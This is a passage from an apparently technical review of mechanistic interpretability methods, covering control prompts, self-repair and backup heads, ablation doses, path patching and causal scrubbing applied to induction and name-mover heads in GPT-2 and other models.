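A head can also act as its own control. If it has the claimed function, ablating it should matter on prompts that require that function and make little difference on others. This tests whether the head is important on all prompts.

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, used this method on heads that help predict a particular word in only some contexts. One head in GPT-2 helped predict "as" after phrases like "as early" and "as high", but not after "such". Ablating these heads lowered the word's probability more on prompts where they were active than where they were inactive. The p-values were about 10⁻⁵, 4 × 10⁻¹³ and 2 × 10⁻²³ in three sizes of GPT-2.

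These very small p-values come from a test of whether two distributions differ at all, and with enough prompts even a tiny difference can produce one. Neo and colleagues report that the changes in probability were small compared with the original probabilities, so the heads respond to context as claimed but may contribute little to the prediction.

The most demanding control prompts are hard negatives, which share words with the target prompts but lack the feature that should trigger the head. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, looked for heads that find a website's name or IP address in a short record. They varied the record and the question separately:

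| Record in the prompt? | Question | Rival it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | What is the IP address of this website? | none (target prompt) |
| Yes | What is the category of this website? | The head responds to any record. |
| Yes | What does "IP" stand for? | The head responds to the vocabulary. |
| No | What is 67 + 14? | The head matters for any question. |
| No | What is the IP address of this website? | The head responds to the wording of the question. |

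They calculated each head's selectivity as its ablation effect on the target prompts minus its average effect on the category, vocabulary and arithmetic prompts, and kept heads with a positive value. This rule is lenient because a head can pass even if it affects one control more than the target. For example, if ablating a head has an effect of 0.30 nats on the target, 0.60 on the category prompts and 0.10 on each of the others, the control average is 0.27 and the head passes, though it affects naming the category twice as much as finding the address. Requiring the target effect to exceed the largest control effect would exclude this head.

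Kadir and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise target prompts from the outputs of the 20 best heads in each of five models. It separated target prompts from the first three controls almost perfectly, but it also flagged every prompt in the last row, where there was no address to find. Its training data never included the target question without a record, so it could succeed by recognising the question alone. Discarding heads that responded to vocabulary without a real record fixed this in three Qwen models but not in two Gemma models, where the classifier still flagged every such prompt.

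Control prompts are easy to make for an induction head. In BOS k q m t z w p x, the token t is available to copy, but the current token, x, has no earlier match, so ablating the head should barely change the logit of t. In a phrase like "the United", the model can predict "States" from word statistics, so ablating the head should again make little difference.

The outcome measure must be chosen as carefully for these prompts as for the target ones, because log-probability barely changes when a model is almost certain. In one of the network experiments, replacing the selected heads' outputs in Qwen3-8B lowered the log-probability of the correct address by 0.000 nats, the same as for random heads. The log-probability started at −0.0001, so the odds for the correct address were about 10,000 to 1. Even if the intervention had reduced that answer's logit by 2, the log-probability would have fallen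 only to about −0.0007. Measuring the answer's logit relative to its closest competitor would reveal such a change, so an easy control prompt would not make a head seem more specific than it is.

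## When other components compensate for the ablated head

Ablating a head can have little effect even when the head does exactly what the claim describes, because other heads already do the same job or later components change their output once the head is gone. A small effect is evidence against the claim that the prediction depends on that head alone, but not evidence that the head attends to the wrong token or fails to raise the correct token's logit.

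### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

The best-documented case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, where GPT-2 small has to complete sentences like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to". A simple algorithm solves this task: find all the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

The researchers traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads and induction heads attend back to the first "John" or the word after it. S-inhibition heads move the result to the last word, where it causes the three name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) to copy "Mary".

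The induction heads in this circuit mainly pass on the position of the first "John" instead of doing their usual job of predicting the word after it. When the researchers altered only the position information from the induction and duplicate-token heads, the logit difference between the two names fell at least 88 per cent as much as when they altered the S-inhibition heads directly. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect.

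Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference, which measures the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", by only 5 per cent. If those heads produce the answer, removing them should have destroyed that preference. The researchers then repeated their search with the name movers removed and found other heads writing the answer. They called the eight with the largest effects "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of these heads behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two favour "John".

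In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same compensation on their own prompts. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29 and raised the direct contribution of the eight backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

"Backup" describes what a head does on one task in one model. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) trained GPT-2 small on the task for three epochs. Afterward, backup head 10.10 worked as a regular name mover, and its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8. The negative name movers also became stronger, even though they seem to work against the task.

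### Accounting for self-repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give a way to measure compensation. If nothing else responds to the ablation, the logit of the correct token should change by exactly the change in the head's direct effect, the part that does not pass through later components. Self-repair is the difference:

self-repair = (change in logit) − (change in direct effect).

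Suppose an induction head adds 2.0 to the logit of "sat" and its replacement adds nothing. The direct effect then changes by −2.0, but the logit can do several things. These numbers are purely illustrative:

| Response of later components | Change in logit | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 0 |
| They make up most of the loss | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| They overcompensate | +0.3 | +2.3 |
| They needed the head's output and now do worse | −2.8 | −0.8 |

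The head writes the same output in all four cases. Someone who looked only at the logit change would call the head important in the first and last, minor in the second, and harmful in the third.

Positive self-repair does not always mean that another component took over the head's job. Suppose the head adds 2.0 to a logit, and a later component reads the head's output and subtracts 1.4 from the same logit, leaving a net effect of 0.6. Ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6 and the formula gives 1.4 of self-repair. The small ablation effect is correct here because the head's net contribution to the prediction was only 0.6.

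The formula is of little use for a head that works only through other heads, such as a previous-token head, because that head may have no direct effect for ablation to remove.

### Normalisation and neurons

Rushing and Nanda did the first broad survey of self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. They ablated each head in Pythia-1B over a million tokens and found that later components partly compensated for many of the heads. The compensation varied greatly between tokens and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect.

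Part of it came from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The factor falls to a smaller value, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If no other component responds,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect).

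For example, if the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2 per cent change in scale offsets more than half of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda measured how ablating a head in Pythia-160M changed the length of the residual stream, using the tokens on which the head had its largest direct effects. The stream became shorter on 91 per cent of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, on 99 per cent when they replaced it with its mean, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. For another head, with only normalisation after it, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the correct token even though the head had been helping.

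They estimate that normalisation contributes around 30 per cent, but describe this as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and of the self-repair in another. They also clip each token's percentage to between 0 and 100. Setting negative values to 0 can produce a positive average from noise alone, so the figure is only a rough guide, as they acknowledge.

Another part of the self-repair came from small sets of neurons in the MLP layers. Many of these neurons had been lowering the logit that the head raised, and did so less after the ablation. For one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008, restored at least 10 per cent of the lost direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. The neurons involved changed with the prompt. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 per cent of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded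 in 2024 that self-repair probably had no single explanation.

They also remark, without giving numbers, that induction heads and previous-token heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. If so, when ablating an induction head has only a small effect, the more likely reason is that other induction heads were already active.

### Redundancy among induction heads

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied such heads in a two-layer attention-only model. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the two characters again. The labels were random, so the model had to find the matching image and copy its label. All eight heads in the second layer learned to do this to some extent.

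The trained model was right 99.99 per cent of the time. Ablating any one second-layer head made almost no difference, except for head 3, whose removal lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. But with head 3 as the only second-layer head, the model was still about 98 per cent accurate. Several other heads also did well alone, and heads with stronger induction attention generally did better.

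The eight heads are redundant, but they do not compensate for one another. They are in the same layer, so none reads another's output, and removing one cannot change what the others write. Accuracy stays high because their contributions add up to more than a correct answer requires. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, so redundancy at least can develop without it. *Interpretability in the Wild* had suggested dropout as the cause of backup heads.

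Measuring the logit difference instead of accuracy helps to distinguish redundancy from self-repair. Suppose two redundant heads each add 3 to the difference between the logits of the right answer and its closest rival. Removing one lowers the difference from 6 to 3, exactly its direct effect. In self-repair, the second head instead adds 3 only when the first is missing, so the difference stays at 3. The model still answers correctly in both cases.

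Singh and colleagues recommend testing what each head can do alone as well as what happens without it. Removing all the other heads in a layer would break too much in a large model, so it is more practical to ablate all the suspected induction heads together and then restore them one at a time. If restoring a head brings back much of the lost performance, that head can do the job, even if ablating it alone had no effect.

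### Finding the heads to remove together

Redundancy and compensation are both reasons to ablate heads in groups, but there are too many groups to try them all. GPT-2 small has 10,296 possible pairs of heads and 487,344 sets of three. Choosing the heads in a group by their apparent role can miss some that matter.

*Interpretability in the Wild* tested whether its circuit was missing any heads by removing the same heads from the full model and from the circuit running alone. If the circuit is complete, both should respond alike. They did when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, such as the name movers. But a search designed to find failures found sets whose removal left the two logit differences up to 3.09 apart, which is 87 per cent of the full model's original logit difference. These sets usually mixed heads from several classes, so choosing heads by role would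 have missed them.

Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, looks for backups by scoring every head twice. The experimenter first ablates each candidate in the intact model, then ablates it again with a chosen set of primary heads already removed. The score is the growth in the candidate's effect. These illustrative values show why the difference is more informative than either measurement:

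| Head | Effect with the primary heads present | Effect with them removed | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Always important | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Irrelevant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. This is Σ pᵢ(vᵢ − v̄)², where vᵢ is the change in the logit of token i, pᵢ is its original probability, and v̄ = Σ pᵢvᵢ. The experimenter doesn't have to specify the right answer, and the number of runs grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

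Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads. They scored the ranking by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would score 0.5 on average.

| Ranking | AUC for the eight known backups |
|---|---|
| Ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best of the other intact-model methods tested | 0.665 |
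| Ablation after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two ablations | 0.941 |

Removing other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, gave an average AUC of only 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are missing. Holding normalisation fixed raised the AUC from 0.941 to 0.983, which means the method was not merely detecting the change in scale.

The test somewhat favours the method, because the original study had also identified the backups by measuring their effect after removing the name movers. A separate experiment did not rely on those labels. With the name movers removed, Gong and colleagues held the eight top-ranked heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random sets of eight heads, although results for the random sets varied widely.

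The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. In twelve tests covering four kinds of head, including induction heads, the average rank correlation between the score and the repair each head carried was only 0.12. In all eight other models tested, the induction heads that the method selected completed a circuit better than random heads, but taking the next-strongest induction heads worked as well or better in three of them. A reasonable approach for induction is therefore to start with the prefix-matching ranking and then check for further heads with conditional co-ablation.

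### Learning a gate for every head

Conditional co-ablation requires the experimenter to already know the primary heads. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) avoids this requirement by fitting all the heads at once. The method multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and adjusts the gates to make the model predict the task's answers as well as possible, without changing the model's weights. Starting from these fitted gates, it then fits them twice more, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0.

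| Role of the head | Gate under pressure to keep it | Gate under pressure to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | high | high |
| Interfering | low | low |
| Irrelevant | high | low |

(The irrelevance score is the first gate times one minus the second. The formula in the paper's text swaps the two gates, but its table has them the right way round.)

Nam and colleagues applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, repeating each fit from ten random starting points. Across all tasks, 84 per cent of heads counted as facilitating or interfering in at least one fit, but few did so consistently. On questions about syntax, 68 to 73 per cent of heads were facilitating in at least one fit, but only 0.7 to 1.5 per cent were facilitating in all ten. On mathematics, 74 to 81 per cent were facilitating in at least one fit and 18 to 38 per cent in all ten.

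Redundancy would produce this pattern. If either of two heads is enough, the pressure to remove heads can eliminate one and keep the other, depending on the starting point. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that can each do the task. A low gate in one fit is therefore no stronger evidence against the head's role than a small effect from a single ablation, and the experimenter should check how often the head is kept across many fits. A gate of 0 is also a zero ablation, so a head can count as facilitating because later layers need its constant output.

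### Compensation as a standing influence

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026) that "self-repair" comes from influences already present in the intact model, although the term suggests that components switch on in response to damage. For example, head 10.7 in GPT-2 small normally lowers the logit of the name that the name movers promote. If they promote "Mary" less, head 10.7 also lowers the logit of "Mary" less, which restores some of what was lost.

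A complete ablation cannot distinguish a steady influence like this from a backup that switches on, because it gives only one point. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps. They used pairs of prompts with opposite answers. If a component has activation a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, they set it to

a(λ) = (1 + λ)/2 × a + (1 − λ)/2 × a′.

The number λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the component is unchanged, at λ = 0 it is halfway between the two prompts and favours neither answer, and at λ = −1 it has its partner's value. At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component r contributed to the correct answer. They did this by replacing its activation with the one it would have on the partner prompt under the same kind of intervention. Their proposed law is a straight line:

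Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ.

Here ownᵣ is what r contributes at the neutral dose, and γᵣ is the slope. If γᵣ is negative, r contributes more as the original signal weakens and is a "counterweight" in the paper's terminology. If γᵣ is positive, r passes the signal on and is a relay.

The main experiments used true and false statements in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One or two neurons in each model carried slightly more than half of its preference for the correct verdict. The researchers changed these neurons and measured 81 later directions, mostly single neurons, whose weights were linked to words for truth or falsity. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

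They then applied the method to name movers 9.6 and 9.9 in GPT-2 small. Ten heads of the published circuit are in later layers, where the change can reach them:

| Head | Role in the published circuit | Slope | Follows the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −0.886 | yes |
| 11.2 | backup | −0.127 | yes |
| 10.2 | backup | −0.084 | yes |
| 11.6 | backup | −0.058 | yes |
| 10.0 | name mover | −0.055 | yes |
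| 11.10 | negative name mover | −0.035 | no (curved) |
| 11.9 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.10 | backup | −0.018 | yes |
| 10.6 | backup | −0.012 | no (flat) |
| 10.1 | backup | −0.004 | no (flat) |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. Head 10.7's slope is more than twice the other six combined, so by this measure most of the apparent repair is a loss of suppression. Gong and colleagues found a larger role for the backups, but they removed all three name movers and measured only direct contributions. Head 11.10 seems to be an exception because it responds to the name movers largely through head 10.7. When the researchers also controlled head 10.7, head 11.10's response became nearly straight.

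There is good evidence that the response is gradual, but weaker evidence that it is linear. The researchers fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at ½ and −½. In the four larger models, the lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variance at these new doses. But the new doses lie between the old ones, where any smooth curve would fit fairly well, and a quadratic curve had about a sixth of the line's squared error. Beyond λ = −1, the response levels off and is no longer linear.

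Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they tested essentially one task, with GPT-2 small as a limited check, and that they have not ruled out that some components do switch on. A negative slope does not by itself mean that a head opposes the answer in the intact model. The backup name movers, as a group, already favour the correct name before any ablation. The law shows that they take over gradually, which is compatible with calling them backups.

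### Zero and mean ablation as uncalibrated doses

Setting a component to any fixed value v also gives a dose, which follows from the same definition:

λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′).

The experimenter who uses zero or the mean does not choose this dose, and it changes from prompt to prompt. Consider a component whose mean activation is 4, with these illustrative values:

| Prompt | a | a′ | Dose from zero ablation | Dose from mean ablation |
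|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | 5 | 3 | −4 | 0 |
| Its false partner | 3 | 5 | +4 | 0 |
| Pair with a weak contrast | 4.6 | 4.4 | −45 | −5 |

Zero ablation reverses the signal on the true statement, at four times its original strength, and makes the signal on the false partner four times as strong. Mean ablation is neutral for the first pair but not for the last. A dose of −5 moves the activation only from 4.6 to 4, which is large only compared with the tiny difference between the two prompts.

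Real name movers show the same problem. Under mean ablation, the median dose was close to zero for both heads, as intended, but it fell outside −1 to 1 on 40 per cent of the prompt pairs for head 9.6 and 8 per cent for head 9.9. Taking the replacement from another prompt in a balanced set does not solve this. If that prompt has the same answer, the dose is near 1 and almost nothing changes. If it has the opposite answer, the dose is near −1.

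Two studies can therefore report different amounts of self-repair in the same model because they used different doses. Differences in dose could also explain some of the variation between tokens that Rushing and Nanda saw, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test this on ordinary text.

To test an induction head in gradual steps, an experimenter can run the model on BOS k q m t z k q m and BOS k q m w z k q m, where the correct next tokens are t and w. The experimenter then moves the head's output in steps from its value on one sequence to its value on the other, recording the logit difference between t and w and the contribution of each later head at each step. If a later head's contribution changes steadily, that head was already responding to the induction head in the intact model. If the contribution stays flat and then rises sharply, the later head behaves like a backup that switches on.

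## Testing the algorithm step by step

The fourth claim about an induction head is that it finds "sat" by comparing the current token with the marks left by a previous-token head. Ablating either head cannot establish this, because the model might need the head for some other reason. A stronger test keeps only the information that the claimed algorithm uses, scrambles everything else, and checks whether the model still predicts "sat". If the claim leaves out something important, the scrambling removes it and the prediction gets worse.

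### Replacing attention with an idealised rule

The simplest version tests only where a head attends. The experimenter writes down a rule, computes an attention pattern from it, and runs the model with this pattern in place of the head's own. The score compares the resulting loss with two others:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − loss with the rule) / (ablated loss − intact loss).

The score is 100 per cent if the rule works as well as the head's own attention, and 0 if using the rule is no better than ablating the head.

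Adam Scherlis's experiment, mentioned earlier and printed with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, tested both heads of the induction circuit this way:

| Head | Rule for its attention | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | the previous position, always | 99% |
| Induction | the first token and exact one-token matches | about 65% |
| Induction | the same, plus two-token matches | about 75% |

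The usual description of the previous-token head is almost complete. The usual description of the induction head includes only one-token matches and leaves out about 35 per cent of what makes its attention useful. Adding two-token matches reduces the omitted share to about 25 per cent.

This method bypasses the head's queries and keys, so it can't show how the head finds its target. A head that used the position-copying version of induction would get the same score. Scherlis had to look at the weights to see how the head finds its target. The induction head's QK circuit drew mainly on the previous-token head, which copies a token's identity into a separate subspace of the residual stream. The QK circuit then translates that identity back so that it can match the current token.

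### Path patching

The experimenter has to intervene on the routes between components to test where a head's queries, keys and values get their information. *Interpretability in the Wild* introduced path patching to make such interventions and measure how one head affects the queries, keys or values of another. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to any set of routes from input to output.

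Suppose a model has two components, f₀ and f₁, that each add their output to the residual stream. The final output is

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x.

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the model. Path patching treats these as four separate inputs:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀.

To test the claim that f₁ doesn't use the output of f₀, the experimenter changes only x₃, the copy of the input that reaches f₁ through f₀. If f₀ doubles its input and f₁ squares its input, then setting every copy to 1 gives 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. Changing x₃ to 2 gives 25 + 2 + 1 = 28, so the claim is false. Replacing the output of f₀ everywhere would instead give 25 + 4 + 1 = 30, which combines f₀'s effect through f₁ with its direct effect.

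A language model's inputs are whole texts. The paths that should matter under the claim get the real text, and all other paths get a different text. If the claim is right, the output should barely change.

The choice of the second text determines what the test can detect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave GPT-2 short prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which the model completes with a number 88.1 per cent of the time. When they added noise to the input of head 5.6, the rate fell to 82.5 per cent. When they gave the head a prompt with a different number instead, the rate was 88.0 per cent. The head may help the model recognise that the previous token is a number, without affecting which number the model predicts next. Similarly, if both texts in an induction experiment contain a repeated sequence, the test does not detect heads that only signal that something has repeated.

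### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) is a more general method, which also tests claims about what each component represents. A hypothesis consists of a diagram of the claimed algorithm and a mapping from each step in the diagram to a part of the model. It allows two kinds of replacement:

1. If the hypothesis treats part of the model as irrelevant, its value can come from any other input.
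2. If the hypothesis holds that part of the model represents some feature, its value can come from any input on which that feature is the same.

For example, suppose the key at position 4 in BOS k q m t z k q m represents only the preceding token, m. Position 4 in BOS p z m w k q p z also follows an m, so replacing the first key with the key from that position should not affect the result.

The method starts at the output and works backwards, making as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows. In an experiment on a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, a single run combined parts of up to 51 different inputs. Path patching is the special case that uses only the first kind of replacement and needs only two inputs.

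### How much of induction the standard account explains

Redwood Research used causal scrubbing on a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Heads 1.5 and 1.6, in the second layer, looked like induction heads, and head 0.0 looked like a previous-token head. The researchers tested the model's predictions on web text after tokens for which repetition usually predicts what comes next better than word-pair statistics do. They didn't check whether induction gave the right answer in each case, because they also wanted to explain when the model uses induction.

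The intact model had a loss of 0.160. When the researchers replaced the outputs of both induction heads with their outputs on other texts, the loss rose to 0.213. A hypothesis that recovers 100 per cent therefore brings the loss back down by 0.053.

The first hypothesis was the standard account, that the induction heads' values and queries come only from the token embeddings and their keys come only from what the previous-token head copies from one position back. Testing the three parts separately recovered 90 per cent of the difference for the values, 79 per cent for the keys and 51 per cent for the queries. Testing all three together recovered only 35 per cent, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

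The result shows that the two-head circuit accounts for only about a third of what these two heads contribute, even in a very small model. This did not surprise the researchers, and some of the people who wrote the original induction paper guessed roughly the right figures when they heard about the experiment.

The researchers then refined the hypothesis several times:

| Hypothesis | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
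|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| 1. Add the average behaviour of all first-layer heads | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| 2. Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
| 3. Leave four first-layer heads unscrambled | 97% | 98% | 97% | 91% |
| 4. Describe three of those heads by a simple rule | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |
| 5. Add exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 97% | 94% | 89% |

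Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token, so they change its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads may have learned to read the changed version. In the first refinement, the researchers therefore let the induction heads use the output of every first-layer head, but took those heads' attention patterns from another text. This drops the claim that only the embeddings and one previous-token head matter, but still rules out any dependence on how the first-layer heads adjust their attention to the current text.

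The second refinement also lets queries and keys include information about the two preceding tokens. This allows longer matches, such as a match on both "D" and "urs" in "Dursley", so it drops the claim that the heads match only one token.

The third refinement accounts for heads 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which often attend to every copy of the current token. Head 0.2, for example, attends from " Democratic" to all the earlier occurrences of " Democratic". Taking these heads' attention from a different text disrupts this pattern, because the copies there are in other places. The researchers therefore left these three heads and the previous-token head unscrambled when computing the queries and keys. This recovered 91 per cent, the highest score of the refinements, but it explained the least about the algorithm's steps because it allowed four heads to do whatever they normally do.

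The fourth refinement replaced some of that freedom with a specific claim. In the first layer of this model, every copy of a token has the same value vector, so attending to earlier copies has the same effect as attending only to the current token. The researchers split each of the three heads' outputs into two parts, the output the head would produce if it attended only to the current token, and the remainder. They used the first part for the queries, scrambled the remainder, and returned to the second refinement's more restrictive treatment of the keys. The result fell by 5 points to 86 per cent, a small drop given that the hypothesis now specified what the three heads contribute.

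The last refinement concerns the previous-token head, which does not always attend one position back. In "I've", for example, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". The researchers listed a few such cases, involving quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and full stops, and took the head's attention from another text only if both positions or neither were on the list. This recovered another 3 points.

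These lapses are compatible with Scherlis's finding that exact previous-token attention recovers 99 per cent. A head can do well under an idealised rule and worse under scrambling because the rule removes the head's lapses, whereas scrambling takes attention from another text and can move a lapse to a position where it does harm.

The figures also show why the parts of a hypothesis need to be tested together. Someone who tested only the values and keys would have thought the standard account nearly right. In every row, the joint result is within two points of the product of the three separate results, as one would expect if each mistake independently weakened the heads' useful output. For the standard account, that product is 0.90 × 0.79 × 0.51 = 0.36.

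### The same circuit under a stricter measure

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues repeated the experiment on what appears to be the same model, with the same three heads in the same roles. They tested all tokens rather than a selection and changed the measure. Causal scrubbing had compared the average loss before and after scrambling. They instead averaged the absolute change in loss at every token, then divided by the average absolute change when both induction heads got the wrong text. A hypothesis scores 100 per cent only if the scrambling it allows leaves the loss at every token unchanged.

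| Part of the standard account | Causal scrubbing | Path patching |
|---|---|---|
| Values | 90% | 64% |
| Keys | 79% | 53% |
| Queries | 51% | 49% |
| All together | 35% | 28% |

The path-patching version of the claim about keys was more lenient, because it let the previous-token head use any earlier token. It still scored 26 points lower, so the score depends heavily on the measure and the choice of tokens.

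Similar refinements also raised the joint score. Including what the first-layer heads contribute from the relevant positions brought it to 48.6 per cent, and allowing three-token matches brought it to 55.2 per cent.

To find out what was still missing, the researchers looked at individual tokens where the loss changed. In one text, "Newport Folk Festival" appears before "Newport Jazz Festival". The intact model wrongly predicts a second "Folk" by induction, so weakening induction improved the prediction of "Jazz". Elsewhere, the patched model was worse at predicting that words such as "Newport" would appear again.

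Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that head 1.5 also does something simpler, which they call parroting. It attends to earlier tokens of a kind that tends to recur and makes them more likely, whatever came before them. Allowing for this in the keys raised the score to 73.5 per cent. They also tested the three-token version on two subsets of the data. Their figures imply that it explains 76 per cent of the effect where induction helps but only 46 per cent where copying any earlier token helps. (The corresponding figure for all the data is 44 per cent rather than 55.2, so this comparison may cover only head 1.5.)

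A good part of the missing loss therefore came from a second function of the head, not from a flaw in the account of induction. A test on ordinary text measures the effects of both functions, so any hypothesis that covers only induction will score lower.

### What recovered loss means

Recovered loss can be negative, if the hypothesis makes the model worse than ablation does, or more than 100 per cent, if scrambling happens to help. It is therefore not a true fraction of the mechanism that someone has understood.

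The percentage recovered also depends on the baseline, so the figure from Redwood Research's induction experiment can't be compared with those from the parentheses experiment. In the induction experiment, the 86 per cent is a share of the contribution of two heads. In the parentheses experiment, the baseline was the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers. Two partial versions of the hypothesis recovered 88 and 84 per cent, and a version that combined them recovered 72 per cent.

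Using shuffled answers as the baseline inflates scores, especially when the model is confident. Suppose a model that chooses between two answers has a loss of 0.01, and shuffling the answers raises the loss to 5. If a hypothesis is so bad that the scrambled model guesses at random, giving each answer a probability of one half, the scrambled model's loss is 0.69. The hypothesis still scores (5 − 0.69) / (5 − 0.01), or 86 per cent. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues recommend using the loss from an uninformed guess as the baseline, which would give this hypothesis a score of 0.

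**Errors can cancel.** Suppose a model should report whether two bits differ, but it just outputs the first bit, so it is wrong on half of all inputs. A false hypothesis says that it outputs the second bit. This would make the first bit irrelevant, so the experimenter replaces the first bit at random. The model's output becomes random but is still wrong half the time, so the hypothesis recovers 100 per cent of the loss. The mean absolute change would reveal the mistake, because the error on each input moves from 0 or 1 to an average of one half. Cancellation is most likely when the model is bad at the task, as on the induction tests where models with a billion parameters were right only 1 to 5 per cent of the time.

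The absolute measure has a disadvantage too. To score well, a hypothesis has to reproduce any noise in the model's behaviour on every token, even noise unrelated to the algorithm. This is why Redwood Research preferred average loss. Reporting both measures is easy, and a large gap between them shows that some predictions got better while others got worse.

A vaguer hypothesis scores higher. If the hypothesis is that every path matters, the experimenter scrambles nothing and always recovers 100 per cent. More generally, treating several steps as one makes a hypothesis easier to satisfy. For example, the hypothesis that the first layer somehow produces the right keys passes whether or not the layer uses a previous-token head to do it. A score therefore means little without an account of what the experimenter scrambled, and scores can be compared only between hypotheses that are about equally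 specific.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

Redwood Research described several other ways in which causal scrubbing can accept a hypothesis that is wrong or incomplete.

If two features always occur together in the test data, the method cannot show which one the model uses, so the data needs varied gaps and distractors, just as it does for measuring attention.

A hypothesis can also do better on the test because it omits components that work against the behaviour. For example, if a hypothesis about the name movers treats the negative name movers as irrelevant, the test scrambles them, so they no longer lower the logit of the right name. This can offset the effect of also scrambling helpful heads that the hypothesis omits, making it look complete when it isn't.

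Scrambling can improve a model by making its components' errors independent. Suppose two components each add an error with variance 1, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The total error has variance 3. If the experimenter takes the components' values from two different inputs, the correlation disappears and the variance falls to 2. The model may then do better, although the hypothesis ignored a real connection between the two components.

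Redundancy causes another problem, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate with a vote. If five identical heads decide an answer by majority, a hypothesis that includes any three of them gets a perfect score. The test shows that those three are enough to produce the answer, but not that the other two do nothing. Finding the others requires the joint ablations described in the previous section.

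Redwood Research's main proposal for these problems is to let an adversary add whatever details to the hypothesis would most change the scrambled model's behavior. If the hypothesis omits the negative name movers, the adversary can add them and show that the score changes. The researchers also began looking at the loss on individual examples as well as the average.

A few months after publication, Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers, regretted having thought that the meaning of the "loss explained" score was clear, and wrote of the results, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95 per cent would have been a sign that an explanation was basically correct. With much lower scores, Shlegeris could not tell whether the explanations were mostly right but missing some details, or too incomplete to be useful. The proposed solution was to judge an explanation by what it helps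 people do, such as construct inputs that make the model fail.

In a later review, Shlegeris still thought the metric was by far the most reasonable one available, but also thought that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and was glad that the group had stopped trying. Someone pointed out in reply that causal scrubbing had supported some explanations of very small models, including one that does modular arithmetic. The method can therefore give high scores, which makes the low score for the standard account of induction informative.

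### Copy suppression in GPT-2 small

The most thorough test of this kind on a head in a real language model concerns head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, claim that its main job on all kinds of text has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
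2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

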